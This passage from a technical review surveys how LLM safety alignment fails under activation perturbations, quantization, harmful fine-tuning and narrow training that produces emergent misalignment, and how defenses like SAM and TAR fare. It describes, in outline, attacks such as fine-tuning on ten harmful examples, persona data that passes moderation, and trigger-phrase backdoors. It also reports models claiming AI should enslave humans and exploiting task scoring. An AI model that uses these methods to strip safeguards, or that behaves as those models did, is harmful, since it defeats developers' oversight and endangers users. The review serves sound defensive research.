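| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 2.7% | 14.8% |

The protection still worked at the larger size, but it increased needless refusals more there. Chua and colleagues describe needless refusals in the large models as close to the original level, yet the rate in Qwen2.5-72B rose more than fivefold on this test. They also state that larger unprotected models comply more with jailbreaks, but on average that was true of Llama and not of Qwen.

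All these tests used prompts, so they don't show that a HARC model stays safe when someone changes its activations directly. HARC made Llama-3.1-8B much harder to attack with prompts, but fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the model to its original behavior, roughly as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training. Circuit breaking, which alters activations more broadly, gave partial protection until about 400 examples.

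HARC may even concentrate the risk, because if it makes two directions more alike, removing one could also remove much of the other. Chua and colleagues did not test this. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues for several independent routes to refusal, so that no single failure disables them all.

### Random and chosen shifts of equal size

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, compared random shifts with shifts chosen from the model's own gradients. To measure local sensitivity, they recorded the model's original answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and calculated how unlikely that answer became after a shift:

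$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the value is about 1.1 and the whole refusal has a probability of 35%. If a shift lowers each token's probability to 0.5, the value rises to 6.9 and the refusal's probability falls to 0.1%. This probe can find sensitive directions without examples of harmful answers, but it measures only movement away from the original wording. A model that refuses in other words or writes nonsense therefore also gets a high value.

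The study tested 12 models on 100 AdvBench prompts, shifting the activations of one layer at a time while the model wrote its answer. The models have 432 layers in total, so this gave 43,200 tests. The table shows the attack success rate at each model's most vulnerable layer.

| Model | Random shift | Chosen shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before chat training | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% |
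| Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% |

In the two aligned models, chosen shifts did considerably more damage than random ones of the same size. The exact gap is uncertain because the rate for random shifts varied from 42% to 65% when Gu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three random seeds. On a smaller Llama model, the probe's value also rose much more steeply along a chosen direction than along a random one.

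These shifts are large, although the paper calls them small. Gu and colleagues rescale each shift to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it alters, which also gives it the same length. If the mean is near zero, adding a random shift of that length turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The experiment shows that safety fails under large disturbances that leave the model able to write, but it provides less evidence about the model's close neighborhood.

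For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 89% of the prompts got an unsafe answer after a random shift in at least one layer. This headline figure needs even more caution because each prompt had 28 chances to fail, one per layer, and the judge agreed with human labels only 79% of the time in a separate check. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently in each layer, 76% of prompts would appear to fail even if every answer were safe. This problem affects the rates for single layers less.

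Random noise is a more informative test for activations than for weights, because an activation has far fewer dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, where an activation has 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of length 1 typically moves the activation by about 1/64 along any direction fixed in advance. A random shift of the same length to 7 billion weights typically moves them by only about 1/84,000 along such a direction. Moderate activation noise may therefore reveal dangerous directions that weight noise would miss. Latent adversarial training exposes a model to deliberately chosen activation shifts during training, instead of random ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method.

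### Errors from cheaper computation

Operators often accept small errors in activations in exchange for speed. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how such errors affect safety while keeping the weights at full precision. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AdvBench with several published methods. SmoothQuant rounds activations, TEAL sets the smallest ones to zero, and BumbleBee replaces some functions with simpler ones so that a server can run a model without seeing the user's text. The table gives error size as the standard deviation of the error entering one part of each layer. TEAL's errors have a different form, so their size is not comparable.

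| Method | Error size | Perplexity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| BumbleBee | 0.026 | 11.28 | 20.6% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 0.027 | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 4 bits | 0.035 | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| TEAL, 25% set to zero | – | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| TEAL, 50% set to zero | – | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| TEAL, 90% set to zero | – | 206.47 | near 0% |

BumbleBee and 8-bit SmoothQuant made errors of almost the same size, but the attack success rate was twice as high under SmoothQuant, even though SmoothQuant harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text less. The size of an activation error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety. TEAL's result at 25% is the most worrying, because an operator who checked perplexity would have found almost nothing wrong, whereas at 90% the model wrote nonsense.

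Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to ten models and looked for the noise level that made each one most harmful. At that level, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from 1.3% to 56.7% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's from 0% to 37.5%, with almost no change in perplexity. Their main example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is weaker evidence. They write that it reached 69.2% with almost no loss of usefulness, but its perplexity nearly doubled, from 8.05 to 14.79.

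These effects are larger than those *Aligned but Fragile* measured with activation noise on a similar Llama model. The studies used different prompts, judges and noise, so either set of results could be closer to what an operator would see. Both studies found that activation noise can weaken safety while a model still writes fluently.

The noise did the most damage in the first few layers, whereas Gu and colleagues found the most vulnerable layers near the middle of the two aligned models in their table. This may be because Gu and colleagues altered activations only after the model had read the request, while noise throughout the computation can also interfere with recognizing that the request is harmful. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts formed a distinct cluster in the first layer, and the noise spread them out until they overlapped with harmless ones.

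Developers also commonly round the numbers in the KV cache to save memory. The cache stores activations computed from the text so far, so the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Safety collapsed abruptly, at 6 bits (64 possible values per number) in a Qwen model but only at 2 bits (four values) in a Gemma model. The collapse did not show up in perplexity.

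### Who can change the activations

A person who uses a model through a company's website can change its activations only by changing the text, but text alone can change them a lot. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests made in conversation with requests that the model carries out by calling software tools. Average activations differed more between these two settings than between harmful and harmless requests. A refusal direction or safety margin measured in conversation may therefore not apply when the same model works as an agent.

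The company running a model can change its activations directly, usually for harmless reasons, such as rounding them or adding a vector to steer the model. Chua and colleagues tested CAST, a method that adds a refusal vector only under certain conditions. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered harmfulness under attack from 0.430 to 0.355, but it raised needless refusals on another test, XSTest, from 10.9% to 28.3% and reduced the model's average score on general tasks. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when models reason before answering, the reasoning disrupts simple steering along a refusal direction. Operators can also add random noise as a defense. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds it to the vectors that represent the prompt and combines the results for each token of the answer.

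Using gradients to find the most damaging activation shift, as Gu and colleagues did, requires access to the weights and control of the computation. Anyone with both can also fine-tune the model or edit its weights, so resistance to these shifts protects an open-weight model only if fine-tuning and weight editing are harder. Outsiders cannot make these shifts to a model that stays on its developer's servers, so tests that use the operator's actual rounding, steering and tools are more relevant there.

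## Fine-tuning experiments on aligned models

Anyone who can alter a model's activations can usually fine-tune it too, and some companies let customers fine-tune models without seeing the weights. Experiments since 2023 have measured how little training it takes to make an aligned model unsafe, and how far the unsafe behavior extends beyond the subject of the training data.

### Ten harmful examples

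In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train only by uploading examples to OpenAI. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

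| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, used in both training and testing. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Doing the same with the Llama model took five training steps.

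The persona examples contained no harmful text but trained the model to see itself as an agent that always obeys. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. The 100 openly harmful examples also passed the checks OpenAI ran on training data at the time. GPT-4 gave all 100 its highest harmfulness rating, so a stricter filter would have stopped that attack. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing, so its later checks may have been better.

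Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly did less damage, but people use such data without intending to weaken a model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while more passes through the data did not always. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety fell most. The curvature of the safety loss is one possible explanation for why harmless data has this effect. Guo and colleagues add that a few safety examples can restore the refusals, which suggests that the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning.

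### A broader test with stronger attacks

The 2023 experiments covered two models and few training settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and subjected each to nine kinds of tampering:

- Two attacks trained the model on harmless passages from books, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA.
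- Three trained it on harmful requests with compliant answers, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or a French translation of the data.
- Three combined harmful training data with a jailbreak, so that the model learned to give in to a particular framing, style or trigger phrase.
- One left the weights alone and optimized the vectors that represent the prompt.

Each training attack used 1,350 examples. Software searched 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, and the reported score is the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on MMLU-Pro losses. The attack on prompt vectors ran with only one combination because it required so much computation, so its milder results on the larger models may understate the danger.

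Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score also reflects answer quality, so 0.74 doesn't mean the model complied with 74% of requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Training on a framing that presents harmful answers as acceptable was the worst attack for 14 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

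Training on harmless data also raised the scores, but much less. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.35 after the two attacks that used harmless data and 0.85 after the malicious ones. The search looked for the most harmful outcome even when the data were harmless, so 0.35 is closer to a worst case than to the result a typical customer would get.

Some of the selected models may have lost slightly more ability than the 10% limit permits. The exam had 560 questions, so a score of 45% has an uncertainty of about two points from chance alone, while the limit allows a model with that score to lose 4.5 points. Each model's worst score is also biased slightly upward because it is the highest of roughly 320 runs. Correcting for either problem would not make these models look safe.

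### Larger models and models without safety training

The attacks on larger models in *TamperBench*, though a small sample, give no sign that size protects a model from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had inferred that it does from the wider safety basins of larger models. With 30 settings and only 64 harmful examples, LoRA produced higher scores on the larger versions of both Qwen3 (0.86 for 32B, 0.81 for 8B) and Llama-3-Instruct (0.93 for 70B, 0.83 for 8B). The jailbreak framing gave nearly equal scores for the two Qwen models (0.88 and 0.89).

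Very small models scored lower after tampering, mainly because their harmful answers were lower in quality. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. They refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests), but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with finished models, which have also had the developer's later training. In the Qwen3 family, the later training seemed to help slightly. The average after malicious attacks was 0.84 for the base version of Qwen3-4B and 0.76 for the finished one. In the Llama 3 family, the finished models were generally more harmful than the base models. Both 8-billion-weight Llama versions refused 10% of requests after the attacks, so the developer's safety training no longer had a measurable effect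 on the refusal rate. The finished model was still better at following instructions, which made its harmful answers slightly better.

### Models that came with defenses

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or jailbreaks. Most did no better than the original. The version protected by CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, did somewhat better under harmless training, averaging 0.26 instead of 0.35. Under malicious attacks, it matched the undefended model at 0.85.

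TAR, which simulates attacks during training, did best. It reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, and the defended model still refused 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the original. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the original. Part of this drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and a more lenient grader put the score at 24%. A developer using TAR would give up much of the model's usefulness for a modest gain in safety.

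Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models. Four changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9% without preventing the harm. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average attack score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

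These failures may partly reflect how the defenses were applied. Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers for most of them, and could not confirm that one, RSN-Tune, worked even with its inventors' code. They therefore tuned two defenses against a weaker attack, in which at most 2% of the training data were harmful and training lasted no more than 64 steps. After tuning, a defense called Booster cut the post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full LoRA attack, every tuned version still reached at least 0.82. So a defense can keep a model safe near its original weights but fail after a few hundred more steps of fine-tuning.

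*TamperTest*, a framework presented at a 2026 workshop, measures behavior throughout fine-tuning to show where safety is lost, which a test that reports only the worst final model can't do. It combines the measurements into one score.

### Misbehavior outside the training task

All the experiments so far tested whether a changed model complies with harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, studied a different kind of damage, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write flawed code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it told a bored user to try expired medicines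 and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. They had chosen the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the first model's rate was only 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The effect is real in these models, but the 20% figure isn't an estimate of how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

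The control experiments distinguished this broad misbehavior from a loss of refusals. Models trained to accept harmful requests complied with them but did not misbehave as broadly. Models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing explicit harmful requests, so a model could pass a standard refusal test and still give dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and apparently neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the training examples matters more than the flawed code itself.

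Other kinds of narrow data have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Narrow training may cause broad misalignment by strengthening a bad persona the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by removing a small set of activation directions throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This is strong causal evidence for the model studied, but *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect, so the explanation may not hold for every model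 and dataset.

### Which models are susceptible

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, to correct for damage that any fine-tuning might do. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect.

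Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed some behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterward, its shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

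For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.77 is a shift of 0.425, because the behavior worsened by 0.17 out of a possible 0.40.

| Model (size in billions of weights) | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 (14) | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
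| Gemma-3 (4) | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4 (31) | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the change. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 is also hard to interpret, because LoRA did not change the mechanism that combines information across words in 48 of its 64 layers. A different training method might change the model more.

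The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only above 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion. The studies also used different data. Insecure code only weakly causes broad misbehavior in many smaller models, and several of the 13 datasets had stronger effects. But Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of their ranking could be due to chance.

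Their more useful finding is that the eight questions most studies rely on can miss changes in a model's behavior. Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. A single rate indicates roughly how much a model has changed but can miss the kind of change entirely.

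### Whether stopping early is enough

If broad misbehavior appears only after a certain amount of narrow training, that amount is a radius within which the training is safe. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe by this standard at step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs that produced broad misbehavior, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Eight steps of 128 examples is about 1,000 examples, far more than the ten that broke the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that refusals can fail well before broader misbehavior appears.

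Betley and colleagues are more pessimistic about early stopping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge after about 40 steps, but performance on the coding task kept improving long after that. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no run that was clearly better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Whether early stopping works therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. A model could also meet the standard of no significant difference across 720 sampled answers and still misbehave slightly more than before.

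An early-stopped model can also fail when given adversarial prompts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code counterpart.

### Clean test results that depend on the prompt

Developers rarely train on bad data alone. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned, and at most about 2% of GPT-4.1's. But when a system prompt asked for the answer to be written as code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% for models trained on only 20% insecure code.

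In another experiment, they trained the models on recipes that contained poison only if the dish included fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They also retested the control in which users asked for insecure code to teach with. GPT-4.1 had looked safe after this training, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%. The intention implied by the training examples still seems to matter, but a good reason in the prompt can hide the misbehavior instead of preventing it.

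Further training on good data mostly corrected the misalignment. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a GPT-4o model previously trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the code prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt. Even that rate could matter for a company with millions of users, and a test with a few hundred ordinary questions would probably miss it.

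### Accidental and deliberate changes

A customer who fine-tunes a model once gets a single model from the reachable neighborhood and isn't looking for a harmful one, so the risk of accidents is best measured by the typical result of ordinary training. An attacker can try many settings and keep the worst result, which makes the least safe model the attacker can reach the right measure for misuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on 100 harmful examples show a wide gap between the two measures.

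A well-meaning customer can also cooperate with the developer, for example by mixing in safety examples and testing the result. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of safety examples to 1,000 did not lower the rate further, as it was 22.1%.

Attackers can defeat the same precautions when a company trains the model for them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 safety examples and 100 harmful examples that included a trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary harmful requests and 63.3% on requests with the phrase. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers encoded harmful material so that every training example looked innocent, or picked ordinary examples that resembled harmful ones.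 A company can't reliably infer a customer's intentions from the training data.

Emergent misalignment further blurs the distinction between malicious and well-intentioned fine-tuning. A firm may mean no harm when it trains a model on its own code, but if that code is full of unnoticed flaws, the data resemble what a saboteur would use. Even data with no harmful content may have some effect. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of cases after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Rates this low are weak evidence that harmless data makes models malicious, because they depend heavily on the judge and the cutoff.

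### What outsiders can't test

The evidence on refusal is strong for open-weight models of up to 70 billion weights, because finding one harmful and capable model proves that the reachable neighborhood contains one. The evidence on closed models is weaker because the company runs the training, and outsiders choose only the training data and a few settings. Outsiders can't measure how far the weights moved or inspect the model at each step. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

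Researchers also have few closed models to choose from. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, published in June 2026, used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it was the largest frontier model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune. Extrapolating from GPT-4.1 to larger or newer models is risky because the studies disagree about the effect of size. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested were the least susceptible, but LoRA may barely have changed one of them, the Qwen model.

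A company's own training can make its model misaligned, even if nobody else is allowed to train it. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found emergent misalignment in a production training setting, where models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Anthropic reduced it with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues used this method while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When the same instruction was present after training, the model still gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time. They had trained the model on its own answers to imitate that kind of production training, but their experiment was small and artificial. Only the companies can run the same check on their newest models.

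## Training methods meant to keep nearby models safe

Ordinary safety training lowers a loss computed only at the model's current weights, so the loss doesn't measure whether nearby models are safe. Several newer methods include nearby models in the loss and differ mainly in which ones they include.

### Four choices of neighbor

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the safety loss, which is low when the model with weights $\theta$ behaves as the developer wants on the safety examples. Most of these methods also add a loss on ordinary tasks to keep the model useful, but the formulas below omit it.

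Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains on the worst model in a small ball of radius $\rho$ (rho):

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell(\theta + \delta)$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a model for the worst case in its neighborhood, measured by a loss instead of the safety score. Researchers first used SAM to make networks more accurate on new data.

The Gaussian optimizer of Chen and colleagues replaces the worst model with the average over random noise:

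$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(\theta + \varepsilon)\big]$$

Each update draws one noise vector $\varepsilon$, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes one gradient calculation per step, as in ordinary training.

Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, leaves the weights alone and shifts the activations $h(x)$ at a chosen layer:

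$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{\|\eta\| \le r}\ \ell\big(\theta;\, h(x) + \eta\big)$$

The trainer searches for the shift $\eta$ (eta) that pushes the model hardest toward a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite it.

TAR, the defense that did best among the ready-made ones in *TamperBench*, trains on models that have already been through a simulated attack:

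$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\ell(A(\theta))\big]$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after harmful fine-tuning with an attack drawn from a set the developer has prepared. This objective comes closest to the reachable neighborhood, but it averages over the prepared attacks, while a real attacker can choose the most effective one or invent another. If every simulated attack were a single step of length $\rho$ along the gradient of the safety loss, TAR would reduce to the usual approximate form of SAM.

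### One update of sharpness-aware minimization

No one can search a ball in billions of dimensions exactly, so SAM assumes that the loss is a straight slope within the ball. The worst move is then a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$:

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla\ell(\theta + \delta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + 50v^2$. The loss curves 100 times as sharply in $v$ as in $u$. We start at $(3, 0.04)$ with $\rho = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.005$.

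1. The gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5.
2. The worst move is $0.05 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.03, 0.04)$, which leads to the point $(3.03, 0.08)$.
3. The gradient at that point is $(3.03, 8)$.
4. We return to the starting weights and apply this second gradient, which gives $(2.985, 0)$.

An ordinary step would have ended at $(2.985, 0.02)$. SAM moved $v$ twice as far as that step would have and $u$ almost the same distance, so it made its largest correction in the direction where a small change to the weights does the most harm. The straight-slope assumption introduced a small error. The loss at $(3.03, 0.08)$ is 4.91, but another point in the ball, $(3.018, 0.0866)$, has a loss of 4.93.

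SAM computes two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. It also limits weight changes by their length, which depends on how the model is parameterized. In the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$, with input 1 and target 1, the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have zero loss. Within a radius of 0.1, the highest loss is about 0.01 around the first pair and 0.5 around the second. SAM would steer training toward the first pair, but anyone who has the finished weights can convert one pair into the other.

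### Unlearning that resists relearning

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied SAM to unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Their base method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer. They tried to remove the biology covered by WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in *Deep Ignorance*, from Zephyr-7B-beta. They then trained the model again on 20 to 60 examples of the removed material.

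They also tried other ways of smoothing the loss, including adding noise to the weights, penalizing the gradient or its rate of change, and averaging the weights from several points in training. The table shows their results converted to accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25% and lower accuracy is better for the defender.

| Method | After unlearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
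|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| With random noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| With curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| With gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM helped most, especially against the weakest attack. After 20 examples, the model trained with NPO alone had regained 17 points, while the one trained with NPO and SAM had regained 4. After 60 examples, the gains were 37 and 29 points. Adding SAM lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 44% to 42%.

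Fan and colleagues used a radius of $\rho = 0.01$. At 0.001 SAM gave little protection, and at 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning. Fine-tuning usually moves a model much farther than 0.01, so the relearned models probably lay well outside the ball of that radius. If so, the protection came from a property that extends beyond the ball and that the objective does not guarantee.

The SAM version's accuracy also stayed low under adversarial prompts, while plain NPO's rose. The researchers attribute this difference to the first few words of an answer. Plain NPO had barely changed the model's probabilities for those words, and adding SAM changed them much more. SAM also helped when the retraining data had nothing to do with biology, such as news articles, math problems and film reviews.

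### Training under random noise

Chen and colleagues tested the Gaussian optimizer on a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. They trained one copy with AdamW, an ordinary optimizer, and another with noise of size 0.01 in every weight, both for 300,000 steps on web text. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca in the ordinary way. The noise-trained model started with a slightly higher loss on the original web text but forgot less during fine-tuning. Its loss rose by 0.40, from 2.97 to 3.37, while the ordinary model's loss rose by 0.55, from 2.94 to 3.49.

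These figures measure how well a model retains general text. The experiment did not include safety training, so it supports the neighborhood idea only by analogy. If refusal is an old skill that a model loses during fine-tuning, noise in training might preserve it.

A second experiment used shorter training and compared several optimizers at equal distances from the starting weights. The next table shows the loss on the original text after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web pages.

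| Distance moved | AdamW | SAM, radius 1 | Gaussian optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| 0.6 | 3.51 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| 1.1 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| 2.3 | 7.13 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| 3.9 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 6.69 |

SAM preserved old abilities slightly better than the Gaussian optimizer when training moved the weights a short distance, but the Gaussian optimizer did better at long distances. Fine-tuning on math and code showed the same crossover. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the Gaussian optimizer preserves old abilities best holds only at long distances. On C4, the Gaussian optimizer did better only after its loss had passed 4.5, by which point the model had become much worse at predicting the original text. On math, it did better from a loss of 3.56, when the decline was still mild. Which optimizer preserves more therefore depends on the new data and on how far training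 moves the weights. SAM also used twice the computation per step.

They also claim that resistance to noise corresponds strictly to resistance to forgetting, but their own data contradict this. One comparison model was trained with continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random noise. Under the strongest weight noise, its loss was 4.97, much lower than the ordinary model's 7.41. After the shortest fine-tuning run on C4, however, its loss was 4.24, higher than the ordinary model's 3.51, so a developer who tested only with noise would have picked the model that forgets faster.

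### Protecting only the weights that matter for safety

Making a model insensitive to every weight change may use up flexibility that it needs for other things. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, therefore restrict SAM's worst move to a set $S$ of weights linked to safety:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta_S\| \le \rho}\ \ell(\theta + \delta_S)$$

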